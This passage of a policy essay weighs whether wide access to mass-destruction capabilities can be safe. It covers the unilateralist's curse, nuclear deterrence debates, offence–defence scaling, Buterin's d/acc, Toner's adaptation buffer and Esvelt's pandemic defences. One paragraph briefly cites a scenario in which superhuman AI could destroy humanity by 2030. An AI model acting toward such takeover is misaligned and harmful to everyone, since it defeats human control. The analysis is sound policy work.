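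The formula also gives every holder the same P, although some people are more dangerous than others. If the average stays the same, known differences between holders make survival slightly less likely. Suppose two holders each have a 10 per cent chance of acting in a year. The chance that neither acts is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. If one has a 20 per cent chance and the other none, the average is still 10 per cent, but the chance that neither acts is 80 per cent. With chances as small as one in ten million, the effect on survival is negligible. Differences between holders matter more for screening, because a government that could identify the riskiest few could remove much of the risk without restricting the rest.

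By contrast, uncertainty about a P that all holders share raises the average chance of survival, sometimes by a lot. If the total risk is known to be 1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving a century is about 37 per cent. Suppose instead that the risk is either 0.1 per cent every year or 1.9 per cent every year, with equal probability. The average risk is still 1 per cent, but the chance of surviving a century is about 90 per cent in the first case and 15 per cent in the second, which averages to roughly 53 per cent.

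In *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, Sozou (1998) worked out the mathematics of this effect for a different problem, which was how much less a reward is worth when something may prevent it from arriving. If the risk per unit of time is a known constant k, the chance that nothing has gone wrong by time t is e^(−kt). If the risk is uncertain and follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the chance is 1 ÷ (1 + kt), which falls much more slowly. With a mean risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance that nothing has gone wrong after 1,000 years is about 9 per cent, compared with less than 0.01 per cent if the risk is known to be exactly 1 per cent.

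This is limited comfort. The average rises because the true risk might be low, but if the risk is high, not knowing it makes nobody safer. The expected risk in the first year is still 1 per cent, so the effect matters more for predictions about the next thousand years than for a decision about access now.

A safe period is still some evidence of which case people are in. In the example with two possible risks, someone who at first thought them equally likely should, after a safe century, put the chance that the risk is the lower one at about 86 per cent. But only years in which the holders had the capability count. A century in which almost nobody could engineer a pandemic does not show how 180,000 people would behave if they could.

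Together, these corrections could move Sotos's median by orders of magnitude in either direction. His specific lifespans therefore deserve little confidence, especially as nobody has measured P for an act like this and records of past attacks are only indirect evidence. The formula also covers only misuse by individual holders, so it always implies that fewer holders are safer, and it leaves out what those few might do to everyone else.

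### When every holder means well

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that having many holders can be dangerous even if all of them want what is best for everyone. The problem arises when each of several people can alone take an action that affects all the others. Some will overestimate how good the action is, and only one of them has to go ahead for everyone to be affected.

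One example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same, but none had, so the continent had almost no wild rabbits. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The effect resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. The bidders may be right on average, but the highest bid decides who buys the item. Similarly, the most optimistic holder decides whether everyone has to live with the action.

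Bostrom and colleagues model N people who each estimate the value of an action, with some random error, and act if their estimate is positive. If the action is harmful and each person has a probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one person acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Sotos's model uses the same calculation for malice instead of honest mistakes.

The paper assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If the action's true value is one standard deviation below zero, each person has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging it beneficial. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50 per cent. The paper also considers twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. If this were equally harmful, the chance that at least one country went ahead would be about 97 per cent.

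The worse an action is, the less likely people are to mistake it for a good one. If a disastrous action's true value is five standard deviations of judgement error below zero, each person has only about a one in 3.5 million chance of thinking it good. Among twenty people, almost certainly no one would make this mistake, but among a million, the chance that someone would is about 25 per cent. These figures assume that errors follow a bell curve, which makes extreme errors very rare. Extreme errors in judging a new technology may well be more common, in which case even a small group could be dangerous.

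Screening for bad character would do little about this problem, since Austin might have passed any criminal records check. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They could share their evidence first, although this is risky when the evidence is the dangerous information. They could also hold a vote and accept the result even if they still disagreed. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists did something similar when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

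A careful person can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. If she is the only one who would act, everyone else has considered the question and decided against it, which is a reason to doubt her own estimate. In one version of the model, a lone decider does best by acting whenever the estimated value is above zero. With two deciders, each should act only if the estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* similarly argues that whether the curse affects a group depends on how its members reason.

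This correction requires each person to know roughly how many others could act and to trust them to be equally careful. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this. Voting has a similar weakness when there are very many holders, because a single person who ignores the result can still act.

The main objection is historical, and Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, and most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, uses this concession to argue against their proposal.

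The paper offers three replies. People may remember the successes better than the failures. A vote might have supported Ellsberg if it had included outsiders as well as the people able to leak the documents. And past societies may have been so deferential to authority that a bias towards acting alone helped them. None of these replies shows that acting alone was harmful overall, so the objection is a good reason to tolerate mavericks when other people can undo or at least survive their mistakes. It is much weaker for a capability that could end civilisation, because no number of earlier or later successes could make up for one mistake of that size.

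## The case for wide possession: deterrence and the power of the many

In Sotos's arithmetic, each extra holder only adds danger. People who favour wide possession reply that holders also restrain one another. A would-be tyrant has to reckon with an armed population, and a state planning an invasion with a neighbour that could destroy its cities. On this view P, the chance that a given holder attacks in a given year, may fall as the number of holders grows, perhaps by enough to reduce the total risk.

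### Orwell on cheap and costly weapons

In October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima, George Orwell wrote in *You and the Atom Bomb* that the most urgent question about the new weapon was how hard it was to make. When the bomb was still a rumour, many people had believed that once physicists split the atom, almost anybody would be able to have one, and a lone lunatic in a laboratory might blow up civilisation. President Truman's remarks suggested instead that building a bomb took an enormous industrial effort, which only three or four countries could manage.

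Orwell thought this was bad for freedom. He argued that, with some exceptions, ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tend to be despotic, but when it is cheap and simple, "the common people have a chance". He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. He credited the success of the American and French revolutions to the flintlock musket, which was fairly effective and simple enough to make almost anywhere. Rifles were more complex but still cheap and easy to smuggle, and Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence with them, sometimes successfully.

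He believed that every later development had favoured states over individuals and industrial countries over poor ones. The number of states able to wage war on a grand scale fell from five in 1939 to three in 1945. He expected two or three super-states to agree tacitly never to use the bomb on one another, and to use or threaten it only against people who could not retaliate. The super-states would live in a permanent "cold war", and their subjects would lose all power to revolt.

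The superpowers did avoid using the bomb on each other, but Orwell was too gloomy about subject peoples. Dozens of colonies became independent over the next few decades. France tested its first nuclear weapon in the Algerian desert in 1960 and lost Algeria two years later, after a long war against guerrillas who had nothing comparable. So people could sometimes resist a state without matching its most powerful weapon.

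Orwell wrote that if the atomic bomb had been as cheap and easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock, it might have "plunged us back into barbarism", or it might have ended national sovereignty and the centralised police state. He left open which was more likely. Bostrom's "easy nukes" story starts from much the same assumption, but in his more optimistic version the survivors live under strict surveillance, nearly the opposite of what Orwell hoped for.

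### How ordinary people gained political weight

A commenter on the online post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* gives a modern version of Orwell's argument. The post argues that only a central authority could contain cheap weapons that nobody can defend against. The commenter replies that the powerful exploited the masses whenever they could get away with it, until a peasant could learn to shoot a knight dead. Ordinary people then had "threat-value", which the commenter believes is basically why democracy exists.

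The commenter does not think that being useful protects people in the same way, since a slave who mines diamonds is very valuable to the owner but is still enslaved. The commenter also thinks it unwise to rely on the generosity of a powerful few, because many people's urge to dominate others is stronger than their altruism. North Korea's government can deter foreign enemies with its nuclear weapons, but its citizens have nothing similar to deter the government. The commenter concludes that cheap weapons that favour the attacker are good.

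*A Distributed Capacity for Violence*, an essay posted to a mailing list, makes a similar argument in terms of the American constitution. It argues that individuals delegate some of their power to the state and must keep a credible threat of force against it so that it does not exceed what they consented to. The essay also raises the question of what happens when the state becomes too powerful for individuals to resist.

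The historical evidence linking guns to democracy is mixed. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, another online post, lists this link as one of three standard explanations for the rise of modern democracies. The second is that democracies can raise more tax, because people pay more willingly for things they feel they own. The third is that democracies avoid civil wars, because a movement strong enough to win one can usually win an election instead.

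A commenter on that post objects that longbowmen, pikemen and gunpowder were challenging mounted knights by about 1200 and had clearly beaten them by about 1500, long before most of Europe was democratic. China is even harder for the post's argument to explain. It had gunpowder by the ninth century and remained a monarchy for about a thousand years afterward, although peasant rebels overthrew more than one dynasty. Other commenters think what mattered was how much rulers needed particular soldiers. Athens, for example, relied on heavy infantry and skilled rowers, most of them from the middle or lower classes.

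The ability to hurt the powerful may therefore have helped produce democracy in some places, but people also had to be able to organise. It also helped if the state depended on them for soldiers or taxes.

### Why more nuclear states might mean fewer wars

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the best-known case for spreading nuclear weapons in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). He starts from the fact that no world government protects states from one another, so each must provide for its own security. A state can dissuade an attacker through *defence*, which makes an attack likely to fail, or through *deterrence*, which threatens a punishment that would outweigh the attacker's gains, even though a purely deterrent force cannot stop the attack itself.

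Nuclear weapons would make war more likely if they mainly helped conquerors and blackmailers, and less likely if they mainly helped states to defend themselves or deter others. Waltz gives four reasons for thinking that they make war less likely:

1. The closer an attacker comes to a major victory, the more likely the victim is to retaliate with nuclear weapons. An attacker can therefore safely hope only for small gains, which are rarely worth a war.
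2. States take more care when a war could cost them a great deal. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War because they expected an easy victory, but Kennedy and Khrushchev were extremely cautious during the Cuban missile crisis.
3. A state that can deter attackers does not need extra territory as a buffer, so it has one less reason to conquer its neighbours.
4. People usually care more about keeping their own land than an attacker cares about taking it. The attacker knows this, so the threat to retaliate is easier to believe.

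Waltz adds that nuclear weapons make miscalculation less likely. Britain's launch of the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906 made older battleships obsolete, and rivals found it hard to tell who was stronger. A better missile does not make the enemy's missiles obsolete, because missiles do not have to fight each other.

The argument holds only if the weapons can survive a surprise attack. If two states could each destroy the other's weapons in one attack, both would have a reason to strike first. Waltz also acknowledges that a nuclear state may be tempted to attack a hostile country before that country's new arsenal is ready.

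His claim was narrower than the slogan "more may be better." He counted seven nuclear states in the first 35 years, expected there to be ten, twelve or eighteen one day, and thought it fortunate that the weapons had spread slowly. He thought only a national authority could be trusted with the decision to use them. He attributed the peace since 1945 partly to there being only two great powers, which makes it difficult to say how much the weapons contributed.

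In a later article, *Nuclear myths and political realities* (1990), Waltz called nuclear weapons "a tremendous force for peace" and rejected the belief that a breakdown of deterrence would mean Armageddon. *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review in The National Interest, describes his nuclear world as one of "safety nets beneath safety nets". He expected even weak states to become more cautious once they had the bomb, and he thought that if war broke out anyway, a few warheads would probably shock both sides into stopping.

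A good deal depends on this last expectation, because deterrence would have to work every time if one failure could end civilisation.

### Sagan's reply

Scott Sagan argued against Waltz that "more will be worse" in their joint book, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. He drew on organisation theory, the study of how large organisations behave in practice. Waltz writes about states as if each were one person weighing advantages and disadvantages, but military organisations look after the weapons, and they have their own routines and interests.

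Accidents are one result. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. At another base, in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for fighters with nuclear weapons to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway. No threat of punishment could have prevented the mistake, because nobody had decided that an attack was worth the consequences.

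Sagan also thinks that military officers are biased towards preventive war. Their job is to prepare for war, so they tend to see it as inevitable, and they may prefer to fight now rather than wait for a rival to grow stronger. They may also neglect the dull and expensive work of protecting their weapons from a surprise attack, although Waltz's argument depends on that protection. Strong civilian control can correct these tendencies, but Sagan expects many new nuclear states to lack it.

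Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate between Waltz and Sagan "a completely unfair fight", because Sagan has to be right just once and Waltz every time. This fairly describes the burden of proof if a single failure would be disastrous. Waltz would answer that this description ignores the wars that deterrence prevents.

The deadlier a nuclear war would be, the less a new arsenal can add to the risk of one and still save lives overall. Suppose, as an invented example, that a new nuclear arsenal would prevent an average of one conventional war every 50 years, and that each of those wars would have killed a million people. That saves an average of 20,000 lives a year. If a nuclear war would kill 100 million people, the arsenal saves lives overall only if it raises the yearly chance of such a war by less than one in 5,000. If the war would kill a billion, the limit is one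 in 50,000.

History cannot show that deterrence is this reliable. In the 77 years since a second state acquired nuclear weapons, in 1949, no state has used one in war. By the statistical rule applied earlier to the holders of a pathogen, that record is compatible with a yearly chance of nuclear war as high as about 4 per cent. India and Pakistan pose the same difficulty on a smaller scale. *Nuclear Weapons Proliferation and the Efficacy of Deterrence* accepts that the absence of full-scale war between them seems to support Waltz, but asks whether the leaders of every future nuclear state will respond to deterrence in the same way. *Beyond Waltz's Nuclear World* argues that fear of destruction cannot be a permanent basis for order, and that nuclear states will have to build trust.

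### What statistical tests have found

Ordinary war is common enough to study statistically, so researchers have also tested whether nuclear weapons reduce it. In *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009), Robert Rauchhaus compared pairs of states year by year, depending on whether both, one or neither had nuclear weapons. When both had them, war was much less likely, although the two states seemed to take more risks in minor disputes. When only one had them, both disputes and war were more likely. The first result supports Waltz, but the second is harder to reconcile with his argument, because one of two hostile states usually gets a weapon before the other.

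Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller re-examined the question in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), using methods they considered more appropriate. They found that pairs of nuclear states were not significantly less likely to go to war than other pairs. They noted that earlier work had implied such pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war, an implausibly large effect. Pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but not more war. Bell and Miller attribute the additional low-level conflict to states expanding their interests after they get the bomb.

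The disagreement is possible because there are so few cases. Nine nuclear states form only 36 pairs, and most of those pairs had no serious quarrel to begin with. The result can therefore change with the classification of a single conflict. India and Pakistan, which had both tested weapons in 1998, fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, and the deaths were close to the 1,000 that researchers usually require before they call a conflict a war. A real effect could easily go undetected in so small a sample, so Bell and Miller's result does not prove that nuclear weapons have no effect. But it does make the statistics weak support for spreading the weapons further.

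### What deterrence needs

Both studies are about governments. Whether their results could carry over to companies, small groups or individuals depends on what makes deterrence work.

For deterrence to work, the victim must first be able to identify the attacker. An attacker who expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation. A bomb in a shipping container is harder to trace than a missile launch. American investigators took nearly seven years to conclude that Bruce Ivins was behind the 2001 anthrax attacks, and he died before they could charge him.

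Deterrence also requires that the attacker want to survive. Most governments and most criminals do, but the hijackers of 11 September 2001 did not. Threats of punishment would also not stop the people Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Deterrence also requires that the attacker have something to lose that the victim can reach. A state has cities, factories and an army, but a terrorist group may have none of these. Governments can sometimes deter such a group indirectly, by threatening a state that shelters or supplies it. Amodei's disturbed loner also has less to lose than a scientist with a promising career.

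Deterrence faces further problems when a capability spreads by itself, as a contagious pathogen does. A pathogen may infect people for days or weeks before anyone notices, and it may be unclear whether the outbreak was an attack, a laboratory accident or a natural event. Pathogens are also useless for retaliation in most cases, because one released in response to an attack would spread among the victims and their allies as well. The victims could retaliate with bombs or prison sentences instead, but then the bombs or the police would be the deterrent, and letting more people have pathogens would add nothing.

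Deterrence becomes harder as the number of holders grows, because the relationship between every pair has to stay stable. Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, and eighteen would form 153. A million independent holders would form about 500 billion, and no holder could watch all the others, let alone make a credible threat to each of them.

### Hurting the strong and destroying everyone

The commenter who defended threat-value claims that a handful of people will never be able to defeat the strongest powers, because bioweapons are slow and drone swarms can stop other drone swarms. But a handful may be able to harm those powers, and the commenter thinks this is desirable because it gives the powerful a reason to treat others well.

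This leaves out a third possibility, that someone could kill a large part of humanity without defeating anybody. A pathogen could do this even if it spread slowly, as long as it eventually reached most of the world. The commenter allows one possible exception to the claim about defeat, a superintelligent AI with nanotechnology "in a test tube", but adds that humanity would be dead before then.

The historical argument also depends on rebels needing large numbers of people, as they did with muskets and rifles but would not with more destructive weapons. One peasant with a musket could kill one knight, but overthrowing a government took thousands of people angry enough to risk their lives together. A cause that hardly anyone supported could not raise an army, so the power to threaten went roughly to those with a lot of support.

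A weapon that lets one person destroy a city removes this filter. Suppose one in 100,000 people in a country of 10 million would use violence to impose their wishes on everyone else. With rifles, these 100 people are a problem for the police. If each could destroy a city, any one of them would have more leverage than a million peaceful demonstrators and could use it against an elected government as easily as against a tyrant. If two of them made opposite demands, no concession could satisfy both. Power would go to whoever was most willing to carry out a threat rather than to the many.

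The threat-value argument requires the means to hurt oppressive rulers without killing everybody near them. Those means do not have to be very destructive or match the state's own weapons. In the comments on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, one participant argues that guerrillas can make an occupation not worth continuing even for a far stronger power, so a government still needs the consent of the people it rules. If so, people could keep a real check on the state without anyone having private access to weapons of mass destruction. Others in the discussion doubt that this will last, because robots might secure mines and factories without popular support. But people in that position would need a defence against robots, which a weapon that killed everyone would not provide.

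The main defenders of wide possession differ in how far they accept a threshold. Orwell comes close to accepting one, since he admits that a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have meant barbarism. Waltz proposes no limit on destructive capacity, but he does limit who should hold it, and his reasons for trusting a dozen or so governments with nuclear weapons don't support trusting millions of private owners with them. The commenter doesn't accept a threshold, because he or she predicts that small groups will never have a cheap weapon that could overwhelm everyone else. Someone who rejects that prediction can still share the commenter's fear of concentrated power, but would need a different way to guard against it.

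## The case that defence decides where the line lies

Some people fear concentrated power but doubt that private weapons of mass destruction would protect anyone from it. They can instead try to make dangerous capabilities less dangerous by strengthening defences. On this view, no fixed level of destructive power makes wide access unsafe, because a capability that could ruin an undefended society may be tolerable in a well-defended one.

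Epidemics show how much defence can reduce a virus's destructive capacity. Suppose each person who catches a virus passes it to 1.5 others on average. In the standard textbook model, the virus eventually infects about 58 per cent of the population, or 4.7 billion people out of 8 billion. If cleaner air and masks cut the figure from 1.5 to 0.9, each round of infections is smaller than the last, and an outbreak of the same virus that starts with 100 people ends after about 1,000 infections.

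Defence can also make attempts fail. In Sotos's model, someone who could never succeed would not count as a holder, so better defence lowers the number of holders without taking access away from anyone.

### Why more effort on both sides can help attackers first

The *offence–defence balance* compares the resources an attacker needs to cause harm with the resources needed to prevent it. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) asked how this balance changes when both sides put in more resources, whereas people often treat it as a fixed property of a weapon or an era.

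A wall along a border is a simple example. Half a wall is nearly useless because invaders can go round it, so a country that doubles its budget and finishes the wall gets far more than twice the protection. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this with the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along part of its eastern border. France did not extend them along the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap in 1940. They think France would plausibly have done notably better if it and Germany had both had twice the resources.

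They also model a contest over software. A *zero-day* is a flaw that an attacker knows about but the software's developers and users do not. Suppose a program has N flaws, and each side finds them at random, one for each unit of effort. If the attacker spends A units and the defender spends D, with neither spending more than N, the attacker can expect this many zero-days:

A × (N − D) ÷ N

If a piece of software has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect A × (N − D) ÷ N zero-days, which are flaws the defender has missed. Suppose there are 100 flaws and each unit of effort finds one. With 10 units of effort on each side, the attacker can expect 9 zero-days. At 50 units each, the attacker can expect 25. At 90 units each the number falls back to 9, and at 100 it is zero because the defender has found every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this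 pattern *offensive-then-defensive scaling*.

The model has only one attacker, but it extends easily to wide access. Suppose the defender has found 90 of the 100 flaws. An attacker who finds 10 at random will have, on average, one that still works. A thousand such attackers, searching independently, will almost certainly find all ten remaining flaws between them. But if the defender has found all 100, wide access adds no danger, because no attacker can find a flaw that still works.

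Real software may be far from complete defence. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that an attacker is unlikely to have found the same flaws as a defender, so searching for flaws does little to disarm attackers. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that this could be true at low levels of effort. Their model also assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the contest. They expect the effect of better automated search tools to be unclear at first, and to favour defence decisively only if defenders can find a large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

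The pattern also does not apply to every kind of attack. It appears when the defender can eventually cover every point of attack and full cover at a point is enough to stop an attack there. Missile defence probably fails the first condition. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an even chance of hitting. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through, so ten missiles produce 2.5 hits and 1,000 produce 250, even though the ship fires a hundred times as many interceptors at the larger attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever surround itself with a complete wall of interceptors, because the interceptors would interfere with one another. They left attacks with pathogens to future work.

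### Building defences ahead of weapons

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to deliberately tilt the balance towards defence. He set out his programme in a 2023 essay and developed it in *d/acc* (2025). The name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means speeding up protective technologies more than harmful ones, and "decentralized" means doing so without giving more power to a central authority.

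Buterin illustrates this with an imagined outbreak in 2042. Pocket devices can test the air for the new virus a day after scientists sequence it, and hospitals anywhere can make a vaccine within weeks from published instructions. Most buildings already filter their air heavily. About 60 per cent of people wear a mask when their device detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive, which is enough to bring the average number of new infections per case below one. The outbreak ends within two months. No single measure has to work perfectly, and nobody has to force the other 40 per cent to take part.

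Buterin thinks easy defence and political freedom support each other. People who can protect themselves have less need of a powerful protector and can let their neighbours hold powerful tools. If attack is easier than defence, he expects wide access to those tools to bring a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody taking power as a protector and never giving it up. He therefore criticises people who want to decentralise AI but pay too little attention to defence.

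He would accept some restrictions if the danger were high and time short. He would start with legal liability for harm. Owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe would also be liable, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. One way would be to build industrial AI hardware that stops unless three international bodies each renew their approval every week. The approval would cover all such hardware or none, so no government could exempt its own army.

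Buterin calls these measures temporary stopgaps. He estimates that whatever a supercomputer can do, a laptop will probably be able to do about five years later, so a pause is useful mainly because it gives people time to build defences.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin considers a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI could destroy humanity by 2030. He replies that if the strongest AI could transform the physical world that quickly, slightly weaker AIs could fit buildings with sensors and air filters in the same period. This is a fair objection to any forecast in which only the attacker's technology improves, but it requires that the defenders' AIs are not far behind and that people install the equipment before they need it.

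### Using the time before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, starts from the same fall in cost in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025). She points out that training the best AI model keeps getting more expensive, while matching any given level of performance rapidly gets cheaper. A government that wants to control only the most advanced models can watch a few enormous computing centres. But helping a novice make a dangerous pathogen takes a fixed level of ability, so a government trying to stop that ability from spreading has to watch more and more people with ordinary computers.

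She compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* similarly attributes whatever success nuclear controls have had to a physical bottleneck, the supply of enriched uranium.

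Toner instead proposes using the *adaptation buffer*, her term for the time between learning that the most advanced models have or will soon have a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. During that time, governments could stockpile masks, expand disease monitoring, develop vaccines that work against whole families of viruses, and help power and water companies improve their computer security. She offers these as illustrations, since she is not an expert in biosecurity or computer security.

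Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of widely available versions, and researchers can do so by learning to forecast abilities earlier. Suppose experts recognise a danger one year before any model can cause it, and the ability becomes common two years after the first model gains it. The buffer is then three years, so if the defences take four years to build, society is exposed for one year. If a million holders would together produce one successful attack every ten years on average, the chance of at least one in that year is nearly 10 per cent. Another year of delay or warning would prevent this period of exposure.

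Toner predicts that dispersal will happen anyway, and that its safety depends on whether the defences are ready first. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argue that controlling diffusion blocks useful applications and gets harder as more developers build advanced AI. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given capability. This includes repairing damage faster, which lets a society withstand more frequent attacks.

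Toner does not claim this will be enough. If AI advances very quickly, several new threats may arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, and she writes that she does not "particularly like our chances" in that case. Someone might also find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer for that ability.

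### Whether attackers keep the advantage

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* rejects both programmes. In a footnote that names Toner's adaptation buffers, it argues that attackers can put all their effort into whatever the defenders have neglected. Starting two pandemics at once is much cheaper than preparing for several. If monitoring and screening solved the problem of ordinary pathogens, attackers could turn to something else, such as "mirror life", hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise.

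If there are 20 ways to attack and defenders have a 95 per cent chance of closing each one, they have only about a 36 per cent chance of closing all 20. A few attackers may miss a route left open, but somebody will probably find it if there are many. Good defences in one field also do little to protect another, as when a country has good encryption but faces a biological virus.

The footnote also contains a stronger claim, that spending on defence must grow exponentially as threats and attackers multiply, while the cost of attacking grows only linearly. It includes no calculation to support this. If every threat needed its own defence, the total cost would rise in proportion to the number of threats, which is still bad but not exponential. Some defences also work against many threats at once. Vaccine factories and laboratory staff would have to be divided between two simultaneous pandemics,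 but an air filter that removes one airborne virus will usually remove the other. So the objection is strongest against defences designed for a particular weapon.

Another argument is that the balance between attack and defence corrects itself. *A theory of equilibrium in the offense-defense balance*, an online post, compares fears that this balance will be badly upset to predictions that civilisation would collapse when oil ran short. Oil prices rose, but this gave people reasons to find more oil and use less. In the same way, as attacks become cheaper, people have more reason to pay for defence. Some writers are also reassured by long-run figures for deaths in war, which show no clear upward trend despite enormous changes in weapons.

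*Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance, because a low death toll can reflect restraint by those who hold the weapons rather than good defence. Nuclear missiles, for example, are extremely hard to stop, but no state has used one in war. The comparison with oil has the further weakness that a society may get no series of warnings before its first engineered pandemic. Oil buyers could see prices rising and had years to respond, and a company that suffers small thefts every month will also learn to protect itself.

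Amodei thinks biology may favour attackers especially strongly. In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, he worries that sufficiently capable AI models could let people quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. His example of the best case is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. He was answering an open letter in which technology companies said that broad access to AI helps defenders more than attackers. He considers the opposite at least as likely.

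Amodei presents this as a worry and wants it settled by rigorous testing before release. His company sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, although he says it has never asked for a ban on open-weight models. His comparison also depends on when the defenders start. Work that takes years is far too slow if it begins only when an attack does, but it might be finished in time if it begins several years before the capability spreads.

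### Software and pandemics compared

The time defenders need depends on how quickly they can detect an attack, find a fix and deliver it, and on how much harm the attack does meanwhile. The WannaCry attack of May 2017, in which a self-spreading program locked people's files for ransom, was one of the worst of its kind. Covid-19, though not known to have been an attack, shows how quickly the world can respond to a new virus under great pressure.

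| | WannaCry | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Hours | Several weeks after the first infections |
| Time to fix | None, because Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier | About 11 months from the published genome to the first mass vaccinations in Europe and North America |
| Time to deploy the fix | Minutes per computer, but many owners had not installed it after two months | About another year to vaccinate half the world's population |
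| Harm meanwhile | More than 200,000 computers infected, with hospitals and businesses disrupted | About 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, by the World Health Organization's estimate |

Software does better on every row, but WannaCry was easy to detect because it displayed a ransom demand. Spies trying to stay hidden can take much longer to find. In 2020, intruders who had tampered with an update to Orion, a widely used network management program made by SolarWinds, went unnoticed for about nine months. Software fixes are also much easier to distribute than vaccines, because copying a fix costs almost nothing, whereas every dose of a vaccine has to be manufactured, transported and injected.

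Even so, the WannaCry victims had a small adaptation buffer and did not use it. Microsoft published its fix in March, hackers released a tool for exploiting the flaw in April, and the attack came in May. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, but in practice a hospital with an old computer may remain exposed for years.

Delay does much more harm in a pandemic because infections multiply. If cases double every three days, an outbreak found 30 days sooner is about a thousand times smaller. A single case that kept doubling at that rate would pass 8 billion in about 100 days, which is also the target many governments have adopted for developing a vaccine against a new disease. Real outbreaks slow down before then, as people change their behaviour and the virus runs out of people to infect.

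Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that vaccines would come too late against a fast-spreading virus released in many places. He expected that within a decade, tens of thousands of skilled people would each be able to start a new pandemic alone. He proposes ways to shorten each delay in the table, or to finish the work before an attack.

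To *delay* misuse, Esvelt wants governments to ban experiments that would identify which viruses could cause pandemics, make laboratories insure against catastrophic accidents, and require DNA manufacturers to screen their orders. To *detect* an outbreak early, he wants laboratories to sequence all the genetic material in samples such as wastewater and look for anything growing exponentially, which could reveal a virus that nobody thought to test for.

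To *defend* people without waiting for a vaccine, he wants governments to give essential workers comfortable masks that block nearly all airborne particles. Food, water, electricity and policing could then continue even during a very deadly pandemic. He also wants buildings to use lights that kill airborne microbes, if research confirms that certain kinds of these lights are safe in occupied rooms.

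The masks and lights are Esvelt's best answer to attackers' freedom to choose a pathogen, because they don't have to match a particular virus. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, they cover many points of attack at once. If people already have them, they also reduce the time to fix from months to almost nothing. But buying the masks and installing the lights across the world is the kind of multi-year task Amodei describes, and they would do much less against a pathogen that spreads through food, insects or close physical contact.

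### When defence can move the threshold

Defence is most likely to make wider access safe when society can survive the early attacks. Hackers break into computers constantly, and each detected break-in can lead to a fix that protects millions of others. A society can therefore tolerate hacking tools that would have been much more damaging thirty years ago, as long as organisations install the fixes and the most important systems can keep running when parts of them fail. But an attack that shut down electricity across a continent for months could kill large numbers of people before engineers could learn from it.

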